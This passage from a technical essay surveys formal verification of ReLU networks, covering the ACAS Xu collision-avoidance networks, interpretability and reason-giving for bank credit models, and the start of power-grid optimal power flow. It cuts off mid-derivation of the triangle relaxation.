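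| 9 | Intruder near, after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

The two broken properties led to different conclusions. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already hinted at this, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. For property 2, they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. That may well be reasonable, but it means the experts' first attempt at a rule was wrong for 35 of the 36 networks they tried it on, and they might not have noticed without a verifier.

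Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness for one network at five arbitrarily chosen points. Proofs took much longer as the distance from the point increased. At one point, a proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and about four hours for a distance of 0.1. They also stated a global version, which requires any two nearby inputs to produce similar scores, by placing two copies of the network side by side. This doubles the number of units and removes the restriction to a small box, and they proved it only for small networks.

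### The same properties in 2026

Nine years later, these problems are no longer hard for the best tools. The yearly competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Each problem has a time limit of 116 seconds. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours, now takes less than two minutes.

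Katz and colleagues had tried 171 of these problems and found 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, with five timeouts. If all those results were right, the newer tools have solved 20 more problems, 9 with a proof and 11 with a counterexample.

Faster hardware explains only part of this. The three winners used a graphics processor, but the tool nnenum ran without one and still solved 183 of the problems, though the organisers penalised one of its answers. The methods have also changed, and the leading tools now compute bounds on the output for a whole box of inputs at once, then cut the box into smaller ones wherever the bounds are too loose. With only five inputs, few cuts are needed before most units are fixed on or off within each small box.

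Reluplex's developers replaced it in 2019 with Marabou, which also handles other piecewise linear units and can divide one query among many processors. Marabou was not among the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, but other researchers value it because it can produce proofs that a separate program can check. Newer tools still use Reluplex's basic idea of combining logical case splits with linear constraints. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NeuralSAT, which came second that year, as built on the same framework of case splitting and learning from contradictions. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original algorithm to convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues have also run their region-by-region method on the collision avoidance networks.

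The networks have become so easy to verify that researchers now make them harder on purpose. Relusplitter, a problem set in the 2026 competition, contains networks from older problem sets, including these, rewritten to compute the same function with more units that can switch state.

### How a correct advisory can come too late

All of these properties are open-loop, meaning that each one concerns a single output of a single network. The system is meant to keep two aircraft apart over a minute or more, and proving the properties gives little assurance that it will.

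Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks to which the property applies. In this property, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. Even at its top speed of 1,200 feet per second, an aircraft that starts a strong turn at that moment moves only about 30 feet sideways before they meet. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) uses a common definition of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. A turn therefore cannot prevent a near mid-air collision if the two aircraft are at the same altitude.

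Property 5 covers an even later point in the encounter. It requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, and it applies to the network for aircraft that have already lost vertical separation. By Bak and Tran's definition, these aircraft are already in a near collision.

The properties are still useful because they show that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in these situations, where it would be badly wrong. But preventing a collision depends on the advice given 30 or 60 seconds earlier, and on how each advisory fits with the ones after it. A left turn can be sensible in one situation and a right turn in the next, yet an aircraft that alternates between them flies nearly straight. The system also switches between networks as the previous advisory changes, so a proof about one network covers only part of the encounter.

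### Working backwards from a collision

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that the 45 networks prevent collisions from every starting position, and aimed to provide evidence that they do. Bak and Tran attempted the full proof and found that the networks fail to prevent collisions from some starting positions.

The test conditions are idealized. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately. A real system has to cope with noisy sensors, slow responses and intruders that turn. If the system fails even under the idealized conditions, the fault must lie in the advisories.

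Their method starts from the collisions and works backwards. They divided all possible near collisions into small sets, according to the positions, headings and speeds of the aircraft and the last advisory. For each set, they computed exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision. If not, the search drops that path as impossible; otherwise, it goes back another second. If a path leads back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 10 nautical miles, the limit of the system's range), the system can guide aircraft from a safe start into a collision.

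Bak and Tran avoided analysing the networks themselves by rounding the networks' inputs to a grid. All states in one grid cell then get the same advisory, so running the network once per cell is enough. This works for networks of any size and type, but only when there are few inputs. The system they analysed differs slightly from the original, which does not round its inputs, so they replayed each collision on the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again.

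The first attempt divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 sets and usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but did not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this.

They found another case more worrying. The intruder was approaching from behind, and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path. The system then advised a turn that brought the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

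In a third case, the advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction crossed the point directly behind the aircraft. At that point θ jumps from −π to π, so the network's input changes abruptly although the aircraft have hardly moved. Bak and Tran call this a strong candidate for the root cause. Verifying properties of single advisories would probably not reveal the problem, because it involves the change from one second to the next.

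### How much the result shows

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs never has a near collision if the aircraft flies at 1,000 feet per second or faster, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. At speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, near collisions reappeared.

This proof has two gaps. First, it applies only to the networks with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran say it does not carry over to the original ones. Engineers could address this by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, which Bak and Tran think could appeal to certifiers because the controller would then behave like a large table. Second, the analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and two fast aircraft flying head-on can cross the entire 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Because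 the proof covers every starting distance, a slightly different start would often put a check inside the zone, but this is not guaranteed. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

The collisions are firmer evidence than the proof, but their implications for the safety of ACAS Xu are less clear. The paper's title describes the networks as an early prototype, and the experiments do not establish whether the original table would have made the same mistakes. Developers of such systems also don't aim for zero collisions, because no system can protect a slow aircraft from a faster one that manoeuvres to hit it. They estimate how much a system reduces the overall risk across many simulated encounters, and a system could do well on this measure while still causing a few collisions.

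Bak and Tran estimated how rare these failures are by simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal conditions. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 near collisions on average, or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were still losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. The random simulations also missed the more surprising failures. At the same altitude, the fastest aircraft to have a near collision in all 150 million simulations was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

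A regulator could reasonably accept a failure rate of one in 88,000 if the system prevented many more collisions than it caused. But that rate comes from encounters sampled evenly across the whole operating range, and real traffic is not spread evenly. If an airport regularly produced the tail-chase pattern, the rate there could be much higher. Knowing which encounters fail lets engineers check for this and retrain the networks or restrict how the aircraft may fly.

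### Verifying the whole loop

Bak and Tran's approach depends on a small number of inputs and on simple equations of motion. Most closed-loop tools work forwards from a set of possible states. They compute bounds on the controller's output, use these to bound where the system can be one step later, and repeat. The bounds have to include every real possibility, so they usually include some impossible ones too. These accumulate, and after enough steps the set may overlap with the unsafe states even though the real system never reaches them.

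An earlier study used a forward method to analyze a simpler system related to ACAS Xu, with fewer and smaller networks and both aircraft at fixed speeds. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 hours of processor time, while their own method proved safety at the same speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the earlier one can also account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

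*Closing the Loop* (2026) divides current tools into propagative and combinatorial ones. Propagative tools push sets of states forward as described above. Some represent the network and the motion in the same mathematical form, which keeps track of how the two interact but limits how well they can analyse the network. Others analyse the two separately, which handles larger networks but makes the results harder to combine. Combinatorial tools write the whole problem as one large optimisation with on/off variables, which does not scale to large networks. The paper notes that open-loop verifiers have largely avoided these limits, and raises the question of whether a single method could do both jobs.

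Some tools can already verify both single outputs and controllers over time. Kaulen and colleagues describe CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, as able to do both, with controllers such as one that keeps a car at a safe distance. Developers compare such tools each year in the ARCH competition, which covers systems that change continuously over time and has a category for neural network controllers. Problems in that category have included adaptive cruise control, balancing a pendulum, and a simplified collision avoidance system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend. Most involve small systems followed for a limited time, so solving them is still far from a proof for ACAS Xu.

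A neural barrier certificate avoids following the system through time at all. It is a second network, B, that assigns a number to each state s of the system and meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every state in which the system may start.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 one step later.

If the certificate's value starts at or below 0, it can then never rise above 0, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. For example, suppose a controller halves a position x at every step, x starts between −1 and 1, and positions beyond 2 in either direction are unsafe. The certificate B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions, and it is a ReLU network because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

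Each condition involves at most one step, so an ordinary open-loop verifier can check it. The cersyve problem set in the 2026 competition merges the controller, the motion of the system and the certificate into a single network. The verifier checks whether every state the certificate accepts is safe and leads only to accepted states. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples to the other six.

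Finding a certificate is the hard part. The cersyve tasks have between two and six state variables, and their designers trained the certificates specifically to pass verification. For the ACAS Xu prototype, no valid certificate can cover the full operating range, because Bak and Tran found collisions that start from permitted states. A certificate could at best cover a restricted range, such as encounters where the aircraft flies fast enough.

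## Credit decisions at a bank

A US lender that turns down an applicant has to give reasons. The lender's own reviewers also want to know that a scoring model makes sense, for example that a worse credit history never makes a borrower look safer. These demands concern interpretability more than robustness, and a group at Wells Fargo has tried to meet them using the linear formulas inside a ReLU network.

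Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write that the difficulty of checking whether a deep network's reasoning is sound has been "a major obstacle for credit risk applications". Sudjianto worked in the department that reviews the bank's models, so his account is better evidence of what keeps these networks out of credit decisions than the uncited sentence from 2017, although the paper doesn't report how many models were rejected.

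### Reading a network region by region

The program Aletheia runs every training example through a trained network, groups the examples by the activation pattern they produce, and works out the network's exact linear formula for each group. When the network predicts a yes-or-no outcome such as default, each formula is a logistic regression, which uses an S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum into a probability. Banks have used logistic regression for decades, so their reviewers know how to read one and send the model back if, for example, the weight on income has the wrong sign.

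The main test used home loans. Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, describe the sample as 16,000 loans from 2004 to 2014, half of which ended in default. In the full data, only about 1% did. The inputs included the borrower's FICO score, a widely used US credit score, and the size of the loan relative to the house's forecast value. The network had two hidden layers of five units each. Ten units allow 1,024 on/off patterns, and 62 of them contained training loans. The plotted formulas matched lenders' expectations that a higher FICO score lowers the predicted risk of default and a larger loan relative to the house's forecast value raises it.

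Sixty-two formulas are a lot to read, and 14 of the regions contained either a single loan or only loans with the same outcome, which is too little to check a formula against. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merged nearby regions with similar weights and combined the smallest ones with their neighbours. This left three groups, and they fitted a new logistic regression to each.

| Group | Training loans | Share that defaulted | What mattered most |
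|---|---|---|---|
| Main group | 5,602 | 46% | FICO score, loan relative to house value |
| Weak borrowers | 747 | 90% | whether the borrower was behind on payments |
| Strong borrowers | 219 | 15% | whether the loan dated from before or after the 2007 crisis |

The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The merged model scored 0.8388 on test loans. The paper reports two different test AUCs for the original network, 0.8316 and 0.8429, so merging made the predictions either slightly better, as the paper claims, or slightly worse.

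The merged model also differs from the network in that its output can jump at the border between two groups. A ReLU network's formulas agree wherever two regions meet, but the three regressions are fitted separately and may not agree at their borders. A borrower whose FICO score rises by one point could cross a border and be rated riskier even if the weight on FICO has the right sign in all three groups, so a reviewer who only read the weights would miss the problem.

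Another limitation of Aletheia is that it lists only the regions that contain training examples. Next year's applicants may fall into other regions, whose formulas nobody will have read.

### Visiting every region in a neighbourhood

Xu and colleagues, with Sudjianto among them, closed this gap with an algorithm that starts at one input and moves from region to region until it has visited every region in a chosen box. For a network with one hidden layer it works like this:

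1. Write the activation pattern of the starting input as a code, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.
2. Find the units that can switch inside the box. Each unit switches along a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. If the hyperplane misses the box, the unit keeps the same state throughout and the search can ignore it.
3. Flip the digit of one unit that can switch. The new code describes a possible neighbouring region.
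4. Use linear programming to test whether any input in the box satisfies all the inequalities of the new code. If none does, the region is empty, and the search discards the code.
5. If the region is not empty and the search has not met it before, add it to a queue.
6. After trying every digit, take the next region from the queue and return to step 3. Stop when the queue is empty.

When inputs to the two-neuron network are limited to the box within 0.2 of (0.5, 0.2), x1 + x2 is always at least 0.3, so the first unit is always on and its digit never needs flipping. The second unit can switch, because x1 − x2 runs from −0.1 to 0.7. The search starts at code 11. Flipping the second digit gives 10, and the linear program finds an input with that code, such as (0.3, 0.4). The only flip from there leads back to 11, so the search ends with two regions. Over the whole square both units can switch,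 and the search goes from 11 to 01 and 10, and from those to 00.

Extra layers complicate this because the boundary of a second-layer unit is straight only within a single first-layer region and bends where it crosses into another. The algorithm therefore repeats the search inside each first-layer region it finds, using that region's masked weights to work out where the second-layer units switch. It does the same for every further layer. In one of the paper's small networks, with layers of 10 and 5 units, the first layer divided the input square into 20 regions and the second layer divided these into 41.

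Xu and colleagues prove that the search misses no region that overlaps the box. A straight line shows why. Pick an input in the starting region and an input in any other region, and draw the line between them. The line stays inside the box, since a box has no dents. Along the way it crosses the boundary of each unit whose digit differs between the two codes, and no others. Each crossing flips one digit and leads into a region that really exists, so the search will find a chain of neighbours from one end to the other. (If the line happens to hit two boundaries at the same point, moving one end slightly separates them.)

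In the worst case, the program must test and store all 2^M codes, where M is the number of units. Step 2 lowers this to 2^T, where T is the number of units that can switch inside the box, so the method suits small boxes. Xu and colleagues see little reason to search the whole input space anyway, because a network's output is unreliable far from its training data.

A search like Reluplex can rule out thousands of patterns at once, while the traversal has to visit each region separately. But the traversal shows exactly where a property fails, and a user can stop it early and keep the results so far.

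### From regions to checks

Within each region, the program can run any check that works on a linear model. To find the worst score in the box, it solves a linear program in each region and keeps the lowest result. To test monotonicity, it checks the sign of one weight in each region. Because the network's output is continuous, the network is monotonic throughout the box if the signs match in every region.

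The program can also search for a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different decision. For a rejected applicant, this shows the smallest change that would have led to acceptance. Whenever the search finds a closer counterfactual, it shrinks the box to that distance, since no input outside the box could be closer. The final answer is provably the nearest, which gradient-based searches cannot guarantee.

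Xu and colleagues tested the traversal on three properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks and on the digit classifier that failed on 11 of 50 images when pixels could change by up to 0.01. When they raised that limit to 0.05, many of the adversarial images lay in the same region as the original image, so the program found them with a single formula. They also published the region formulas for home loans, but no traversal of a lending model.

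Such a test looks feasible for the home-loan network, since ten units allow at most 1,024 codes over the full range of every input. It would show whether the weights on FICO score and loan size keep the right sign in regions without training loans. For a network with 160 units, the test would be far from feasible over the full range, but it might be feasible in a small box around one applicant.

### Monotonicity in lending models

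The two-neuron network is monotonic in x1 but not in x2. Suppose it scores loan applicants, accepts those with y of at least 1, and uses x2 for income on a scale from −1 to 1. For applicants with x1 = 0.4 the decisions are:

| Income x2 | Output y | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.2 | accept |
| 0 | 0.8 | reject |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | accept |

Somebody at the low end would lose the loan by earning more. Monotonicity rules this out by comparing two applicants who are identical except in the chosen inputs. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), a paper on credit scoring, defines it as

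f(a, b) ≤ f(a′, b) whenever a ≤ a′

where a stands for the inputs that should only raise the score and b for all the others.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking whether a trained network is monotonic is as hard as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers can do both. The tools in the yearly verification competition should therefore be able to check monotonicity, at least for networks of the size a lender would use.

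Monotonicity checks, unlike traversal, have been tested on lending data. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) used loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with 28 inputs, 5 of which should push the prediction in a known direction. Its method trains a network with a penalty for violations, then runs a verifier that solves a mixed-integer program. If the verifier finds a violation, the method raises the penalty and trains again, repeating until a network passes.

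*Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects its output for each applicant. In the example above, an applicant at (0.4, 0) scores 0.8, but an otherwise identical applicant with an income of −1 scores 1.4. The correction can raise the first applicant's score to 1.4, the highest score of anyone with the same x1 and a lower income. Applying this rule to every applicant makes the scores monotonic. But it requires a search for each applicant, and in this example it turns a rejection into an acceptance that the lender may not want.

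A lender can avoid the verifier by choosing a network design that is monotonic for any weights. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) compares eight such methods and two that rely on verification, partly on the same kind of loan data. The older designs limit what the network can learn, which was the main argument for verifying ordinary networks instead. If newer designs remove that limit, which is the goal of this paper, a lender has little reason to train an ordinary network and then prove that it is monotonic.

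Even a complete proof of monotonicity covers only the inputs with an agreed direction, which leaves 23 of the 28 inputs in the Lending Club data unchecked.

Fairness checks can cover all possible inputs at once. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) computes how far apart the scores of two similar applicants can be, and tests the method on two credit data sets. The proof depends on a formula for how similar two applicants are, so someone has to decide, for example, whether a difference in postcode should count. If the formula treats two neighbourhoods as very different, the network can score their residents very differently and still pass.

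### Why exact weights can mislead

The region formulas show exactly how the network computed an applicant's score. In the two-neuron network, the applicants (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.6) differ only in income, x2, and both get a loan. At (0.5, 0.2) the formula is 2·x1, so the weights are (2, 0) and income appears to be irrelevant. At (0.5, 0.6) the formula is x1 + x2, so the weights are (1, 1) and income counts as much as x1.

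Both sets of weights are correct, but the explanation switches abruptly from one set to the other at x2 = 0.5. Two applicants with incomes of 0.49 and 0.51 would get almost the same score but completely different explanations. Kwiatkowska and Zhang criticized heuristic tools such as LIME for this, and exact formulas have the same problem.

The limits of a region's weights can matter more when the bank rejects an applicant. An applicant at (0.4, 0.2) scores 0.8 and is also in the region with weights (2, 0). A lender that read only the weights would say that income played no part in the rejection, but with an income of 0.6 the same applicant would have scored 1.0 and got the loan. The weight of 0 for income is right only for changes small enough to stay inside the region.

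### Explanations that come with a proof

A verified explanation names a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision. It avoids this problem because the guarantee covers every change to the other inputs within a stated range. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) defines the version in which the other inputs can take any value. The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any input would break the guarantee.

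*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) computes such explanations with an ordinary verifier. It goes through the inputs one at a time, and the verifier checks whether the decision would stay the same if the current input varied together with all those already excluded from the explanation. If so, this input is excluded too. If not, it stays in the explanation, and the verifier's counterexample shows how changing it could alter the decision.

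For the accepted applicant (0.8, 0), x1 alone guarantees acceptance, so a program that starts with x2 drops it from the explanation. When the program lets x1 vary as well, the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0), so x1 stays. For the rejected applicant (0.4, 0.2), neither input alone guarantees rejection, so the explanation would include both, correcting the impression that income was irrelevant.

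The order in which a program releases the inputs can affect the explanation. Take a rejected applicant at (0.2, 0.6), whose score is 0.8, and let each input change by at most 0.15. If only one input changes, the score reaches at most 0.95 and the rejection stands. If both change, it can reach 1.1. So a program that starts with x1 releases x1 and returns x2 as the explanation, while a program that starts with x2 returns x1. Both explanations are correct and minimal. Wu and colleagues release the inputs with the least influence on the score first, which usually gives shorter explanations, but other orders can still give different ones.

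They ran their tests on images. The table shows averages for handwritten digits of 784 pixels.

| Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 seconds |
| VeriX with an incomplete verifier | 331 | 106 seconds |
| Anchors (no proof) | 495 | 13 seconds |
| LIME (no proof) | 433 | 9 seconds |

Wu and colleagues tested explanations from Anchors by keeping the explaining pixels and replacing the rest with parts of other images. Only 37 of 100 explanations held through all 1,000 replacements per image. The comparison favours VeriX somewhat, because its guarantee covers changes of at most 5% to each pixel, and these replacements are much larger changes.

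VeriX calls the verifier once for each input, so it makes 28 calls for a lending model with 28 inputs, compared with 784 for an image of a digit. Most later work has focused on larger images instead. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) made the explanations smaller and faster to compute, and *FAME* (2026) produced them for a ResNet, a much deeper image classifier, by using a looser analysis.

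Timeouts would be a problem for lenders too. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) gives the example of a small network with nine inputs, trained on a table of medical data. The standard method returns three inputs as the explanation. The verifier had found a counterexample for one of them but had run out of time on the other two. The explanation is still sound, since it includes everything that matters, but a lender that passed such a list on to a customer might name two factors that had no bearing on the decision. The paper therefore reports inputs with a counterexample separately from inputs the verifier could not settle.

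The stated input range also has to be chosen carefully. If every input can take any value, the guarantee has to hold for impossible applicants, such as somebody with an excellent credit history who has never borrowed, and this makes explanations longer than necessary. A narrow range makes them shorter, but the guarantee then covers fewer cases. If the range is so narrow that no permitted change affects the decision, the explanation is empty.

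### How many formulas a trained network has

The home-loan network had only 62 occupied regions because it was small. Sudjianto and colleagues also counted the regions of larger networks, including one trained on the FICO HELOC data, a public set of applications for credit lines secured on a home.

| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Occupied regions | Regions with one example or one outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
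| Artificial circles | 2 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO HELOC | 35 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |
| Home loans | 55 | 10 | 62 | 23% |

The HELOC network was trained on about 7,900 applications, which fell into 7,423 regions, each with its own formula. At least 6,900 of those regions must have contained exactly one application. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard way to judge the chance of seeing something new, therefore gives a nearly 90% chance that a new applicant falls in a region that contained no training applications. A reviewer who had read all 7,423 formulas would still not have read the ones that apply to most future applicants.

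These counts include only regions with training data. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that typical networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Their estimate grows roughly as the number of units raised to the number of inputs. This is encouraging for a network with two inputs, but with 35 it still allows far more regions than any program could visit.

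A network of this size is not readable, even though it is exactly linear in every region. A verifier can still prove a property of all the regions together, such as monotonicity, that a person can read in one line. This seems to me the more promising use of the regions in lending.

### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that lenders should not use such networks. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she writes that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs, since one that was always right would be as complicated as the black box. She also disputes that simple models are less accurate, and finds that they often perform about as well as complex ones when the data is well organised and the inputs are meaningful.

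Region formulas and verified explanations are exact, so her point about wrong explanations does not apply to them. Sudjianto and Zhang largely agree with her conclusion and recommend inherently interpretable models for regulated industries. But they argue that a ReLU network can be inherently interpretable if its designers keep the number of regions low, for example by penalising large weights in training. On the circle data, this cut the regions worth reading from hundreds to a little over ten.

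They also rate several kinds of model out of four stars. A network simplified in this way gets 4 for explaining single predictions and 2.5 for explaining the model as a whole, the same as a decision tree. Logistic regression gets 4 for both. These ratings are the judgements of people who develop such networks, and they still place the network below logistic regression.

Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to answer, and the best evidence for it comes from the Wells Fargo experiments. When Sudjianto and colleagues merged the regions of the HELOC network, only one group remained, and they concluded that a single logistic regression was enough for that data. Over 100 repetitions the networks had an average test AUC of 0.800 and the merged models 0.805, a difference well within the variation between runs. (FICO had released this data for a 2018 competition on explaining black boxes. Rudin's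 team entered a model that needed no explaining.)

The home-loan results were similar. The three merged regressions together had an AUC of 0.853 on the training loans. The main group's regression alone, applied to all of those loans, had an AUC of 0.854, and the network had an AUC of 0.848. So at least for ranking these borrowers, one formula did as well as three and slightly better than the network.

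Both comparisons come from one team and use fairly small tables, so a lender with millions of customers and detailed transaction records might find that a network predicts noticeably better. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended accurate black boxes more generally. He pointed out that doctors have long relied on drugs without knowing how they work, and argued that careful testing of accuracy should matter more than explanation. His argument is weaker in lending, where applicants have a legal right to reasons. On the published evidence, I think Rudin is right about credit data of this kind. A lender should compare the network with a logistic regression before paying for a verifier.

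### What US bank supervisors ask for

When the Wells Fargo group wrote these papers, the main US guidance on bank models was a 2011 letter called SR 11-7. Sudjianto and Zhang describe evaluating a model's "conceptual soundness" as one of the letter's critical expectations, and say this is difficult when the model is opaque. They also quote a 2021 handbook in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their AI models.

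The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Two other federal regulators issued the same text. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but its principles apply to other AI models, which would include a ReLU network that scores loans.

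The new guidance keeps conceptual soundness as a part of validation but gives banks flexibility in how they establish it. According to the guidance, reviewing the theory behind the design may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical for others. A set of region formulas or a proof of monotonicity could serve as an interpretability measure, but so could something much simpler. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* states that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, but the validation section of SR 26-2 contains no such requirement.

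The guidance does not set enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of its models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. So the guidance does not bar neural networks from lending or require a bank to provide a proof. A US bank that rejects a network as too opaque in 2026 does so because of its own policy or concerns about other laws.

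Under the guidance, a bank should also compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. A verifier cannot help with this, because a network can be monotonic, robust and well explained and still predict repayment poorly.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

The most important rules for a rejected applicant are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which sets out the details. They apply to lenders of every size and to every kind of model. A lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

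Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, including every principal one. The commentary does not prescribe a method for choosing them, but one it suggests is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants who only just qualified. This is simple arithmetic in a logistic regression, because each factor has the same weight for every applicant.

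In a ReLU network, the applicant and the people who only just qualified may be in different regions with different weights. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.2), x1 is the only reason for the rejection according to the local weights. If the same applicant is compared with a successful one at (0.4, 0.6), who has the same x1, the only reason is income. The choice of comparison doesn't follow from any theorem about the network, so a lender would have to make it and defend it.

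A verified explanation better meets the accuracy requirement, because the lender can prove that the listed factors were enough for the refusal. But Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and a minimal explanation can omit one. The applicant at (0.2, 0.6) had two correct explanations, one naming x1 and the other naming x2. A lender that reported only the first would omit x2, which mattered just as much. The lender could avoid this by computing every minimal explanation. That is feasible for a handful of inputs but soon takes a lot of computation, since 28 inputs have about 268 million possible subsets.

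The nearest counterfactual would often be more useful to the applicant, because it shows what would have changed the decision. Regulation B does not require one, and its commentary allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant. A lender that offers counterfactuals has to limit the search to changes the applicant can make, because the nearest accepted applicant may otherwise be ten years older or have taken out the same loan before the 2007 crisis.

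## Power grid operation

Grid operators adjust the output of power stations to match demand as cheaply as possible without overloading any line. A calculation called optimal power flow finds the best setting for each generator from the loads, meaning the power drawn at each point of the grid. The points where lines, loads and generators meet are called buses.

Wind and solar power make conditions harder to predict, so operators have to solve the AC optimal power flow problem more often and for more scenarios. A trained ReLU network can estimate the answer much faster than an optimiser. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) reports measured speed-ups of 40 to 60,397 times, depending on the design and the grid.

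The neural network could propose settings that overload a power line. The line then heats up, and if protective equipment disconnects it, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload too. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, call the lack of guarantees a major barrier to using these networks, but they cite no operator who rejected one for that reason.

The specification is easier to write for power grids than for images or loans, because every line and generator already has a physical limit. An approximate network will probably break some limit slightly, so it is useful to know how large the violation can be. Venzke and colleagues find the worst case by maximising the violation over every permitted combination of loads. If the maximum is zero, the network respects the limit for all of those loads.

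### Turning a ReLU unit into inequalities

Researchers write the network and the grid's operating limits as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such problems once linear constraints replace each ReLU unit.

Let z be the weighted sum that enters a unit and h the unit's output. Suppose z always lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l is at least 0 the unit is always on, and if u is at most 0 it is always off, so neither case needs anything new. Otherwise the encoding adds a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and four constraints:

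| Constraint | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | the output could be negative when z is negative |
| h ≥ z | the output could be too small when z is positive |
| h ≤ u·a | the output could be above 0 while the unit is off |
| h ≤ z − l·(1 − a) | the output could be above z while the unit is on |

When a is 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so with h ≥ z, h must equal z. When a is 0, h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so with h ≥ 0, h must be 0. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect, because z is always between l and u. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the encoding matches the network exactly if l and u are valid bounds.

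A solver usually starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, because this turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Raising a loosens h ≤ u·a but tightens h ≤ z − l·(1 − a). The largest possible h is where the two limits meet, which gives

h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

On a graph of h against z, this is a straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle, which gives the triangle relaxation its name. The real unit follows the two lower edges, while the relaxed unit can be anywhere in the triangle. Any limit that holds for the relaxed network therefore also holds for the real one.

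### From 3 down to 2

In the two-neuron network, both weighted sums lie between −2 and 2. The triangle relaxation therefore gives

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2

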